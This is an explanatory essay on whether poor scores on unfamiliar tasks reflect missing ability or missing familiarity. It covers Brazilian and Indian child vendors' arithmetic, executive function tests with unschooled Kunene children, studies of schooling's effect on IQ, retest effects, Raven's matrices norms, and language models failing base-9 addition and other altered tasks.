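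The schoolchildren also evidently knew which calculations a sale requires, since with paper and no time limit they got 96% of the imaginary sales right, compared with the sellers' 76%. They did worse in the pretend market, where they also had to give change, and the researchers note that the game may have distracted them. In the later study, the researchers took away the paper and set a four-minute limit, and only 10% gave the right change. Pupils also had to solve Vishal's problem without paper, although 96% of those in the earlier Delhi study had used it on the written test. The 1% result is therefore better evidence of their mental arithmetic than of whether they can apply arithmetic to shopping.

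The pupils' written arithmetic was weak too. To find the price of eight carrots at 23 rupees each, some added 23 eight times or drew tally marks and counted them. In MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work vs. school*, Banerjee says of the pupils, "They learned an algorithm but didn't understand it." The tally marks support this, but they also show that the pupils had trouble with multiplication itself, which a change of setting would not have fixed.

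### One ability or two methods?

Banerjee and colleagues think that sellers and schoolchildren each relied on the methods they had learned in their own setting. Sellers who were given a bare sum turned to written procedures they had never mastered. In Delhi, only 4% of sellers used pen and paper to price something they sold, but 58% did so for abstract problems read aloud. Schoolchildren had only the written procedures and used them too slowly for a market.

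If so, the single school subject "arithmetic" may rest on separate methods, each learned in one place for one purpose. A comparison among the working children supports this. Those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on Vishal's problem. Children who are good at written work may be more likely to stay at school, so the comparison doesn't prove that schooling caused the difference. Whatever the cause, their advantage on abstract problems did not carry over to a purchase.

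The vendors' methods and the school's are not entirely separate, however. To take 58 from 253, a Recife vendor might take away 53 to reach 200, then the remaining 5 to reach 195. A pupil would write the numbers in columns and borrow from the tens and the hundreds. Both methods work because a number can be split into parts and the parts subtracted one at a time. The vendors used this rule reliably, though they couldn't state it and lacked the notation and the written routine. In *Revisiting Mathematics in and out of School*, Carraher and Schliemann recall that they were at first tempted to think the vendors had a "different mathematics", but later changed their minds.

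Street methods also have limits. Vendors often multiply by repeated addition, which works well for four coconuts but is very slow for large numbers. And since they learn what selling requires, they may never notice other facts about numbers. Someone who always adds up prices has little reason to discover that 3 items at 50 cruzeiros cost the same as 50 items at 3 cruzeiros.

It is still unclear why sellers who got stuck on a school sum didn't try the method they used at work. Carraher and colleagues saw no sign that the Recife children checked their written answers against the problem, and a child who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to try another way. But this can't explain why some Kolkata children gave up on 413 ÷ 3 without trying. Banerjee suspects that lessons lead pupils to think there is only one proper way to find an answer. A seller who believed this might think market methods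 weren't allowed. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

Some sellers do carry their methods into school. Saxe (1988), in *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, studied Brazilian children who sold sweets in the street when inflation was 250% a year. Many had barely been to school and read large numbers poorly, but they could identify banknotes with the figures taped over. The sellers were much better than children who didn't sell at deciding whether one sweet for 200 cruzeiros or three for 500 would bring more profit. Sellers who also went to school used their street methods on school problems, and used a few school methods when selling.

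The two findings are compatible because Saxe studied how children solved problems, whereas Banerjee and colleagues mostly compared scores. A child may use a street method at school and gain little from it. Banerjee's team looked for such a gain by comparing scores on sums that are easy to round, such as those with a number ending in 9, with scores on other sums. The working children got 67% of the easy-to-round sums right and 64% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

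Failure to transfer probably explains more of the failures in subtraction than in division. Sellers subtract every time they give change, yet about half failed the written subtraction. Many of them evidently knew a way to subtract but didn't use it, or used it badly, on the test. Market work gives little practice in anything like written division. In Kolkata, 45% of the working children still at school could do it, compared with 3% of those who had left. On average, those who had left had not completed fourth grade, when Indian schools teach division. The simplest explanation is that many of them had never learned it.

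## Do executive function tests measure a universal capacity or a skill learned at school?

Executive function is the set of mental skills that people use to control their attention and behaviour in pursuit of a goal. *Principles for Adapting Assessments of Executive Function across Cultural Contexts* (Jukes, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists its usual parts as inhibitory control (ignoring a distraction or holding back a habitual response), working memory (keeping information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (shifting between rules or demands). People need these skills to cook a meal or mind a herd as much as to sit an exam, so researchers have mostly assumed that the standard tests measure something universal, unlike a test of long division, which depends on schooling.

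Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *The cultural construction of "executive function"* by giving the tests to children who had never been to school. Some of the oldest responded in a way that is rare among British children after the age of five.

### The tests and the children

In the card-sorting test, a child sorts pictures by one feature, such as colour. The experimenter then asks the child to sort the same pictures by another, such as shape. In the countries where most of the research takes place, almost all three-year-olds keep using the first rule, and almost all five-year-olds switch to the second. The test is easier in one respect than the card sorting that Kpelle adults found hard, because the experimenter names the new rule, so the child doesn't have to discover it.

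Luria, the psychologist who asked villagers about white bears, also devised a hand game. The experimenter makes a fist or shows an open palm, and the child copies the gesture for 15 turns, then makes the opposite one for the next 15. In the verbal fluency test, children name as many animals or foods as they can in two minutes. In forward span they repeat a list of unrelated words, and in backward span they repeat it in reverse order.

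The rules of these games are arbitrary, and the word lists have no use beyond the test. Kroupin and colleagues argue that thinking about such material matters far more in "schooled worlds", their term for industrialised societies shaped throughout by formal schooling, than in farming or herding communities. Yet almost all the evidence on executive function comes from schooled worlds. A review they cite found 26 studies comparing cultures, of which only three included places with limited schooling and none tested a population without any.

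Their own study included 283 children in four groups. Two groups came from the same closely related peoples, the Himba, Twa and Zemba, in the Kunene region on the border between Namibia and Angola. The Tsimane children in Bolivia went to school but usually shared no language with their teachers. Only the UK children, recruited at a university science event, lived in a schooled world.

| Group | Children | Ages (mean) | Schooling | Over-tens who kept to the old card rule |
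|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 76 | 3–15 (7.7) | High quality | None |
| Kunene, schooled | 70 | 6–18 (11.7) | High quality | 1 of 41 |
| Bolivia (Tsimane) | 73 | 5–17 (10.6) | Limited | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, unschooled | 64 | 5–17 (9.7) | None | 7 of 20 |

Kroupin and colleagues avoid calling the last column a count of failures, because "failure" suggests that a child's development has gone wrong. They call switching the canonical response.

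### What the scores show

The researchers left out children who failed a comprehension check. In card sorting, for example, a child had to sort correctly by the first rule before the switch counted. At least 90% of every group passed this check, and at least 97% passed the one for verbal fluency. Every child passed the checks for the hand game and forward span. Among the remaining children, after adjusting for age and sex, the UK group did better than every other group on every test.

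Thirteen of the 20 unschooled children over ten switched rules, so children can evidently learn to switch without going to school. The other seven did not switch. Because the sample is small, the true share of such children who don't switch could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%.

The paper also states that unschooled Kunene children were 61.4 times less likely to switch than UK children, and that schooled Kunene children were 7.9 times less likely. These figures are ratios of odds, not of probabilities. Under the paper's statistical model, a UK ten-year-old has roughly a 99% chance of switching, or odds of nearly 70 to 1. Dividing those odds by 61.4 gives an unschooled Kunene ten-year-old slightly better than even odds, or about a 53% chance. For a schooled Kunene child of the same age, the chance is about 90%. The gap between 99% and 53% is large, but it makes the UK child about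 1.9 times as likely to switch as the unschooled Kunene child, not 61.4 times.

The row labels in that table are in the wrong order, which affects the comparison between the two Kunene groups. As printed, the table shows the unschooled children doing better than the schooled ones on every test, with a lead of 13 words in verbal fluency. These numbers belong to the UK children, as the paper's other table shows. With the labels corrected, the schooled Kunene children did reliably better than the unschooled at card sorting and at the hand game, where they got about one and a half more turns right out of 15. Their small leads in verbal fluency and forward span could be due to chance.

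On those two tests, the large gap was between the UK and everyone else. UK children named 13 to 15 more words than the other groups, though Kroupin and colleagues concede that the UK children may have known more names for animals. In forward span, 27 of the 76 UK children remembered more than four words, compared with seven of the 207 other children, who were older on average. People can hold roughly four items in working memory without tricks such as silently rehearsing the list. Kroupin and colleagues suspect that children may not learn these tricks outside schooled worlds. If so, a good rural school doesn't seem to be enough to teach them, since the schooled Kunene children remembered slightly fewer words than the Bolivian children, whose schooling was worse.

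In backward span, all the UK children and 91% of the schooled Kunene children reversed at least two words. The paper reports that 50% of the Bolivian children and 22% of the unschooled Kunene children "did not", although the experimenters gave examples and repeated the instructions up to four times. The 22% is almost certainly the share of unschooled Kunene children who succeeded, because the paper's discussion refers to a large majority of children without good schooling who did not reverse the words. On that reading, about 63% of the children in the two groups combined had trouble, compared with about 37% if 22% is the share who failed. The exact figure is worth checking in the paper's supplement.

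In the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025), Joseph Henrich, a co-author of the paper, calls the Kunene comparison a kind of natural experiment and concludes that "it's really about schooling." The paper more cautiously describes the causal role of schooling as unconfirmed. This caution is justified because scores differed clearly by school attendance on only some of the tests, and the researchers did not decide who went to school. Communities with schools may differ from those without in other ways, such as how much contact they have with towns.

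Poor nutrition, stress or genetic differences might also lower scores. Kroupin and colleagues reply that if the card test measured only brain development, a third of the unschooled children over ten would be behind British five-year-olds. Ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger siblings, which British five-year-olds would not be asked to do. A severe general delay is therefore implausible, but hardship could still have a smaller effect.

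### Could unfamiliarity explain everything?

One of the paper's reviewers suggested that the scores might reflect only familiarity with tests. The planet prompt supports this idea, because a few words removed most of the difficulty Brazilian adults had in reasoning from strange premises. Kroupin and colleagues answer that children who plainly understood a task, such as forward span, still got very different scores. They also think school and traditional ways of learning differ so much that it would be surprising if both left people with the same skills. A "skill" in their sense need not be especially valuable, and they give juggling on a unicycle as an example.

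The first answer depends on how much the comprehension checks covered. A child can sort cards correctly by colour and still not realise that the new rule replaces the old one. A child who copies hand gestures perfectly may be reluctant to do the opposite of what an adult does, which Jukes and colleagues think is likely in places where children learn mainly by imitating adults. The check for forward span is more convincing, because a child who repeats three words has understood the whole task, and longer lists only add words. But it can't show how hard the child tried on the longer lists. The check for backward span was useless because it required children to reverse some words, which was also what the test measured.

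Passing a check therefore rules out serious misunderstanding of the part it covers, but a child may still be uneasy or unsure what the adult wants. Each child sat alone with an unfamiliar experimenter in a place like an empty classroom or a large tent. This may have felt stranger to a child who had never had a teacher.

*Cultural variation in cognitive flexibility reveals diversity* (Legare, Dale and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence against the reviewer's suggestion. The researchers gave two tests of flexibility to 60 American preschoolers and 60 South African children of the same age who had not attended preschool. One was a version of card sorting with three rules. In the other, children saw a picture of an imaginary creature and heard that it "is a", "lives in a" or "holds a" something with a made-up name. They then had to choose another picture that the new word fitted, which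 meant attending to a different part of the picture when the wording changed.

The two groups did about equally well on the word test, and older children did better in both groups. In card sorting, the Americans made roughly 60% of the possible switches and the South Africans roughly 40%, and the older South African children did no better than the younger ones. If unfamiliar adults or flat pictures had been the main problem, the South African children should have had trouble with both tests. Their difficulty seems to have been specific to sorting by arbitrary rules, although the study can't show whether they lacked the skill or saw no reason to use it. Kroupin and colleagues also mention a study in which mostly unschooled adults did better than Western adults on a flexibility test that involved less arbitrary decisions.

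### Fitting the test to the child

A score on any of these tests depends on what children are willing to do as well as what they can do. *Adaptive habits* (Niebaum, Zengilowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that Yucatec Maya children in Mexico refused to take a test that required false answers, such as "night" for a picture of the sun. Japanese children, who usually wait until everyone has food before they eat, wait longer for a treat than for a present. American children, who are used to waiting to open presents, do the opposite, which is a crossover like the one between wire and pencil.

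Jukes and colleagues describe six ways a test can clash with local habits. Children may not be motivated to follow the instructions, or may be uncomfortable alone with an adult. They may be used to remembering things that belong together rather than random lists. They may value care over speed, dislike giving silly or wrong answers, or know little about the subject. When a talking puppet gave instructions to preschoolers in rural Pakistan, they sat motionless, which made their scores meaningless. American children tend to enjoy being instructed this way.

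Translating the instructions would not have solved that problem. Jukes and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers first study local customs with help from people in the community. Researchers might adapt the test by assessing children in groups, or by replacing a random list of words with a shopping list. They should then ask children how they understood the instructions, try the test on a small group, and check in a larger group whether scores predict how well children manage everyday tasks.

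Such changes can also alter what a test measures. A shopping list is easier to remember because its items go together, so it may require less working memory. Waiting to eat takes little self-control for a child who does it every day. Jukes and colleagues advise keeping abstract tasks when the aim is to predict how children will do at school. They also accept that some of the differences between schooled and unschooled children may be real differences in capacity, which researchers can't separate from the effects of a test that doesn't suit the children until they improve the test.

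### The 2026 exchange

In April 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the Kunene study, printed two letters about it and a reply. Mazzaferro, Obradović and colleagues (2026) argued in one letter, *The case for contextually grounded executive function measurement*, that the standard tests "do not validly assess EF in non-Western contexts". They thought the study mostly added to existing evidence that poorly suited tests don't capture how children use executive function.

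This is a good reason not to treat the low scores as a deficit, and Kroupin and colleagues don't. But it doesn't show that the seven older children would have switched rules in a better-fitting test. To find out, someone would have to change the test, as Cole and colleagues did with their matchboxes. Kroupin and colleagues left the tests unchanged because they wanted to know what psychologists had been measuring with them.

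In *Reply to Mazzaferro et al. and Niebaum*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of aligning a test with the people who take it. Instrumental alignment, which they say they did, means translating the test, adjusting the wording and using examples that people recognise. Special alignment means choosing tasks that suit what people already find familiar and comfortable, and Kroupin and colleagues object to making this a general requirement.

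Their example is a Himba girl who spends her days herding and may later go to school. A test based on herding would show how well she controls her attention now, but a standard test might better predict how she will cope in a classroom, where much will be unfamiliar and uncomfortable. They also criticise an earlier study by Obradović and colleagues, which took children's failure to switch rules as a sign that they hadn't understood the task and left the result out of its main analysis. They argue that if switching between arbitrary rules is a skill that some societies teach, the study discarded evidence of it.

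The original paper imagines a Himba psychologist who finds that children in Boston are very bad at herding and designs a herding video game for them. Their scores improve, but the game still measures a skill that matters mainly to herders.

The distinction is useful, but the same difficulty can fall on either side of it. Suppose a child won't contradict an adult. If the tester wants to know whether the child can hold back an impulse, having to contradict an adult is an auxiliary demand and should be removed. But the child's refusal is relevant if the tester wants to predict how the child will behave in a school that expects pupils to play such games. Testers have to decide what they want to know before they can decide which changes to the test are fair.

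In the second letter, *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, Niebaum (2026) used the study's own data and found that scores rose with age on all five tests among the unschooled Kunene children. The tests therefore can't be measuring only exposure to school.

Niebaum also compared executive function scores with mathematics and reading scores in the two rural groups that went to school. Of the 18 comparisons, 17 showed a statistically significant link. After Niebaum adjusted for years of schooling, almost all the links were still positive, but only six were significant. Age might explain some of the remaining links, since Niebaum didn't adjust for it. Simply copying hand gestures had no clear link with either subject. This suggests that the other links didn't just reflect cooperation with the tester, although nearly all the children may have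 copied the gestures too well for differences to appear.

Niebaum's results show that the tests can detect meaningful differences within a group, but not that scores are comparable between groups, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. An English vocabulary test might show which pupils in a French class have studied hardest, but it couldn't show whether French children know fewer words than English children. Kroupin and colleagues accept the links with schoolwork, but suggest they arise because mathematics and card sorting both require people to handle arbitrary rules. The data fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that a general capacity helps with both.

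The two sides ended the exchange closer than their letters suggest. Kroupin and colleagues had originally asked psychologists to use "executive function" either for a universal capacity or for the culture-specific skills the tests require. In their reply, they accept that the term could cover both, as long as researchers define it more broadly.

### The missing evidence from outside school

The unschooled children had no mathematics or reading scores, so Niebaum's analysis can't show whether the tests predict anything about their lives. Kroupin and colleagues know of no study that has compared executive function scores with how people fare outside schooled worlds. Henrich told the Harvard Gazette that people in the communities where the team works can recognise individual cows and name their owners, and bet that children in Boston would be terrible at this. He may well be right, but the study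 didn't test it, and recognising cows is a different skill from switching between rules.

Researchers could start to fill the gap by asking adults who see children every day. In *Executive Function from Observation and Reflection Tool (EFFORT)*, Obradović, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire that describes the same kinds of behaviour everywhere but lets researchers add local examples. Following a long set of instructions might mean playing a board game in one place and cooking a meal or learning the movements of a prayer in another. In a trial with 1,738 children in seven countries, adults' ratings agreed to some extent with children's scores on direct tests. However, the questionnaire was designed for children who attend preschool or primary school, so it can't yet be used to answer the question for unschooled children like the Kunene group.

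Researchers could investigate this by testing how well unschooled herders' children switch between rules for sorting cards, and recording how well the same children keep track of animals or carry out a long errand. If the children who do better on the card test also do better at this work, the test measures something useful beyond school, even if schooling raises the average score. If they do no better, the test probably measures a skill these children have little use for.

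## Does schooling build abilities or familiarity with tests?

The researchers in Kunene couldn't separate the effects of school from those of everything that goes with it, and most comparisons of schooled and unschooled people have the same problem. Parents who send their children to school may be richer or live nearer a town than parents who don't. Pupils who find lessons easy also tend to stay in school longer. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots and found that those with higher IQs at age 11 tended to complete more total years of schooling (a correlation of 0.42).

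School also changes many things at once. A child learns to read (often in a new language), practises sitting tests, and gets used to adults asking questions they already know the answers to. Any of these might raise a test score, but only some would make the child better at reasoning or remembering.

### Literacy without school

In *Literacy without Schooling*, Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the effects of reading and writing separately from those of attending school. They could do this among the Vai of Liberia, who invented their own writing system, in which each character stands for a syllable, and learn it outside school, usually from a friend or relative. Some Vai also read Arabic, which they learn for religious study, or English, which they learn at school. If literacy changes how people think, adults who can read only Vai should do better on reasoning tests than neighbours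 who can't read at all.

According to Spinuzzi's (2018) notes on Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, literacy acquired outside school had no general effect on thinking and did not substitute for schooling. Vai readers did do better than non-readers at some specific tasks, such as discussing the grammar of sentences. Living in a town was the only factor consistently linked to sorting objects by category, which fits Scribner's earlier results with Kpelle adults who lived near a road or worked for wages.

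Nobody assigned people at random to learn the Vai script. Those who take the trouble to learn it are probably keener or quicker than their neighbours, if anything, which would exaggerate the effects of literacy. That makes the lack of a general advantage fairly convincing, but only for literacy as the Vai use it, mostly for letters and records. Years of reading textbooks might have other effects.

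### Birthdays and school-leaving laws

Most school systems admit children by date of birth. In countries where nearly everyone goes to school, researchers can therefore study the effect of an extra year of school by comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date. If the cut-off is 1 January, a child born on 31 December may start school a year before a child born the next day. Children in the two groups are almost the same age and their families are unlikely to differ much on average, so a later difference in their scores probably comes from the extra year of school.

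Few children are born that close to the cut-off, so researchers use whole grades. Suppose the oldest children in a grade, nearly a year older than the youngest, score 3 points higher. If the next grade scores 9 points higher on average, about 3 of those points come from being a year older and the other 6 from the extra year of school. In 1989, Cahan and Cohen compared over 12,000 Israeli children aged about 10 to 12 in this way and found that a year of school improved scores on all 12 of their tests, by about twice as much as a year of age. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence, but neither lessens nor widens the impacts of socioeconomics and genetics*, did something similar with 6,567 American children. Schooling improved the children's working memory and reasoning on new problems, as well as their knowledge.

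The method assumes that the age trend within a grade would continue smoothly past the cut-off, which is hard to check. The comparison can also be biased if parents enrol bright children early or schools hold slow ones back, because the grades then differ in more than age and schooling.

Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but some areas made the change earlier than others. How much schooling the law required therefore depended on where and when a boy grew up, not on how clever he was. Brinch and Galloway compared the IQ scores of over 100,000 men, tested at about 19 when they entered military service.

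Many boys would have stayed at school anyway, so the reform raised average schooling by less than two years. Researchers allow for this by dividing the rise in average IQ by the rise in average schooling. For example, if average schooling goes up by half a year and average IQ by one point, the estimated effect of a full year is two points. The estimate for Norway was 3.7 points. This calculation assumes that the reform affected IQ only by keeping boys at school longer, not, for example, by bringing in better teachers. It also measures the effect only on boys who would otherwise have left as soon as they could.

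Without such an accident, researchers can compare people who had the same IQ score as children but went on to have different amounts of schooling. This is weaker evidence, because those people had reasons for staying in school or leaving, and because childhood tests are imprecise. Of two children who both score 100, the one who later goes to university is more likely to have had a bad day when taking the test, so that child's score will tend to rise later even if university has no effect on it. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (2024) makes this criticism in detail and finds that the apparent effect of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for such errors.

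### How many points is a year worth?

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined results from all three methods, covering 615,812 people. They converted the scores to the IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) of 15.

| Method | People | Average age at final test | Gain per extra year of school |
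|---|---|---|---|
| School-entry dates | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |
| Changes in compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Adjusting for earlier test scores | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |

The methods have different weaknesses, so all three would be unlikely to show a gain if schooling had no effect. The size of the gain is less certain. Studies of school-entry dates tested children while they were still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. Many of these studies also used tests of material taught in class, such as arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others, so direct teaching explains part of the effect but not all.

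Nearly everyone in these studies had been to school for years, so the results can't show how several years of lessons would change a Kunene child who has never attended. Multiplying the gain per year by the number of years would be a guess, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains add up. The first years might well matter more than the ninth or tenth.

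### General ability or particular skills?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, or general ability. If schooling raised *g*, it should improve scores on every kind of test, with the largest gains on the tests that depend most on *g*. If it taught particular skills, some scores would rise and others might not.

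Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested these possibilities with their Scottish group, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at about age 11. At about 70, the group took ten different tests. The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, schooling affected the later scores only through *g*. In the second, it affected *g* and also some tests directly. In the third, which fitted best, it affected individual tests but not *g*. This model linked schooling to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to a test of memory for stories.

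All three of those tests measured working memory, and one involved repeating numbers backwards, much like the backward span test that most unschooled Kunene children had trouble with. Extra schooling made no difference to how well the Scots did this, possibly because they had almost 11 years of schooling on average, with little variation. If children learn to handle such lists in their first few years at school, the benefit would not show up in a study of people who all had those years. The researchers suggest that learning basic reading and mathematics might improve general ability.

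The evidence for separate skills is also weaker than the ranking of the models suggests, because all three fitted the data well, with only small differences between them. The researchers had only one childhood test, so they couldn't measure how each skill had changed. Almost 60 years of work and ageing had passed since that test, so an early effect on *g* could have faded.

Even if the third model is right, a particular skill is not the same as familiarity with tests. Remembering stories better, for example, is useful outside an exam. Learning one skill at school can also help with another. In *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, Gilbert and Kim (2026) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned 30 American schools to start a reading programme in first grade or to carry on as usual until third grade. Children who had the full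 programme later did better in mathematics too, and better reading explained about half of the gain in mathematics.

That may be transfer, but the format of the mathematics test offers a simpler explanation. Its released versions contained only word problems and no plain arithmetic. Reading was an auxiliary demand, so children who read better could show more of the mathematics they already knew. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from reading the problems better and how much from being better at mathematics.

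### What people gain by taking a test twice

Another way to estimate the effect of familiarity is to give people the same test again without teaching them anything. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, combined 122 studies of 153,185 people and found that scores rose with repetition but stopped rising after the third test. A 2025 review, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, reports an average gain of about 6 IQ points when people retake an identical test and a little over 3 when they take a different version. Some experiments find much larger gains. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people, who gained about 10 points each time they were retested.

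People who retake a test improve almost as much when the new version changes only the surface of the questions as when the test is identical. They must therefore have learned something about how to solve the questions, and remembering the answers isn't the main reason they improve. Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, gave 960 people four tests twice, about a month apart, under randomly assigned conditions. Their results were consistent with people learning while they take the test. The gain was much smaller when the first test was adaptive, meaning that a computer chose the questions to suit each person's ability.

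What people learn from taking a test once could make their second score a better or worse measure of ability, according to Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) in *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*. The second score is more accurate if people are less anxious and now understand how to respond, but less accurate if they have picked up a trick that works only on that test. The paper cites research by Lievens and colleagues in which second scores reflected general ability less, and memory more, than first scores did, which suggests that people had learned tricks. Scharfen and colleagues also think it unlikely that simply repeating a test could improve a complex ability.

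An hour or two with a test can therefore raise a score about as much as a year of school. This doesn't mean pupils gain only test practice from that year. A Norwegian boy who left after seven years had presumably sat plenty of tests already, and the benefit of repeating a test levels off after three or four attempts and shrinks over time. By contrast, Ritchie and colleagues describe a study of people in England who were about 14 when the law changed in 1947. Those who had to stay at school an extra year still had better memory and executive function scores at about 70.

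Practice helps most at the beginning, and most people in the retest studies had probably been taking tests since childhood. An unschooled adult who has never taken a test may therefore improve much more on a second attempt than they did.

### Solving a matrix puzzle

Psychologists hoped to avoid these problems with tests that use no words and require no school knowledge. The best known is Raven's Progressive Matrices, which John Raven introduced in 1936. Each puzzle is a pattern with a piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it from a set of options. (Researchers now give similar grid puzzles to AI models.)

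Harder puzzles often use a grid of nine cells that follow several rules at once. The example below is invented, but its two rules, rotation and addition, are among those that Weber, Jelen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Vertical line, square at top left | Line leaning right, square at bottom right | Horizontal line, both squares |
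| Middle row | Line leaning right, square at bottom left | Horizontal line, square at top right | Line leaning left, both squares |
| Bottom row | Horizontal line, square at top right | Line leaning left, square at bottom right | ? |

The line turns 45 degrees clockwise at each step from left to right. The squares in the first two cells of a row appear together in the third. In the bottom row, the line goes from horizontal to leaning left, so it must be vertical in the missing cell. That cell must also contain two squares, one at the top right and one at the bottom right.

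Solving this takes several habits but no knowledge of geometry. The solver has to see the eight drawings as one problem and the gap as something to fill. Working along the rows matters too, because someone who works down the columns will find the turning line but not the rule for the squares. The solver also has to treat each drawing as a set of separate features, with one rule for the line and another for the squares. Gay and Cole's cards required much the same habit. Finally, the solver has to assume that turning a line makes it different, although in everyday life turning an object, such as a knife, usually doesn't make it a different object.

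Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, collects evidence that people don't all share these habits. When Waodani adults in Ecuador copied printed patterns with coloured blocks, they often rotated the design and chose colours seemingly at random, then said their copy was "the same". In Colombia, some Aruaco participants couldn't arrange the blocks at all, though they managed verbal tests. Ugandan students handled verbal tests much as English students did but struggled with blocks.

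These studies were small. A verbal test also poses a different problem from a pattern of blocks, so success with words doesn't prove that someone could work out the logic of a matrix. Jahoda's study in Ghana comes closer to showing that familiarity matters. Teenagers there scored fairly close to an English group on Raven's test, but only after considerable practice with it.

Experienced test-takers can also sometimes rule out the wrong options on a multiple-choice test without fully understanding the pattern. To prevent this, Weber and colleagues used a version in which people build the missing cell themselves.

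### Whose scores count as normal?

Testers interpret a raw score on Raven's test by comparing it with norms, which are the scores of other people of the same age. In India, the published norms for the children's version come from 338 pupils at private schools, where 94% of the parents had a diploma or degree. About two-thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools. In *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026) applied the norms to 1,752 of those pupils, aged 8 to 11, in Delhi, Hyderabad and Patna, and found that 78.5% fell in the bottom tenth, with an IQ of 80 or lower.

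If the norms suited these children, only about 10% would score in that range. It isn't plausible that nearly four-fifths of the children had a serious intellectual difficulty, and a school that took the scores literally would send most of its pupils for special help. Both groups went to school, so school attendance can't explain the difference between them. The private pupils came from richer and better-educated families, and they probably had better lessons and more experience with puzzles and pictures.

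Vogelzang and colleagues drew up new norms from the government pupils' own scores. A teacher can use these to see which children are behind their classmates, but they don't explain why the two groups differ. Vogelzang and colleagues attribute the low scores to bias in the test rather than any innate difficulty with reasoning. The scores can be explained without an innate difficulty, but poverty and poor teaching could hold back reasoning itself as well as familiarity with puzzles. Separating these two effects would take an experiment, such as teaching some of the pupils how matrix puzzles work and measuring how much of the gap remains.

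## Do language models fail altered versions of familiar tasks because they cannot reason?

Developers make a language model by training a large network of adjustable numbers to predict text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A training program then adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this over an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code. They usually then train the model to follow instructions, and often to solve mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

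Researchers outside an AI company usually can't find out what a model's training data contained, because the data are vast and companies often keep them secret. This makes it hard to tell whether a problem is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training examples. A model may answer correctly because of contamination, the presence of test items or near copies of them in the training data. Writing new questions only partly solves this, since the training data may include thousands of questions of the same type.

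In 2023, researchers tested language models on counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one rule changed so that remembered answers no longer work. One example is addition in base 9.

### Adding in base 9

In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, we carry when a column reaches ten, so 45 + 28 = 73. In base 9, we carry at nine. Five and eight make thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the answer is 74. Anyone who understands carrying should be able to adjust, but someone who has only memorised base-10 sums will write 73.

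In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested this and ten other altered tasks on four models. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4, the strongest of the four, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

GPT-4 might have ignored the instruction to use base 9, so the researchers also asked it for the next whole number after a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18). GPT-4 got 90% of these right. Even with a 10% error rate in each of a sum's two columns, it would still have got about 81% of the sums right, so misunderstanding the base explains only part of the failure.

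Wu and colleagues also tried showing GPT-4 some worked examples first.

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 16 examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% | 100% |

GPT-4 could probably already add in base 8, since a single example could hardly have taught it how. The request for step-by-step reasoning had also lowered its score, since it scored 82.3% in base 8 without that request. Base 9 is less clear, because scores rose slowly and levelled off below those for base 10. Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. That suggests its skill depended partly on how often each base appeared in its training data.

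Some of the other tasks produced even larger gaps. GPT-4 had to give the coordinates of three objects from a description using compass directions. It placed all three correctly 98% of the time on an ordinary map and 9% of the time when the map was turned upside down, although it always passed the check on which way the new directions pointed. When asked to draw a house upside down with a line at the top of the picture, it moved the line correctly but left the house upright. This resembles a child who keeps sorting cards by the old rule. Song, Han and Goodman's (2026) survey of such research, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, similarly describes models as often sticking to learned patterns when the context changes.

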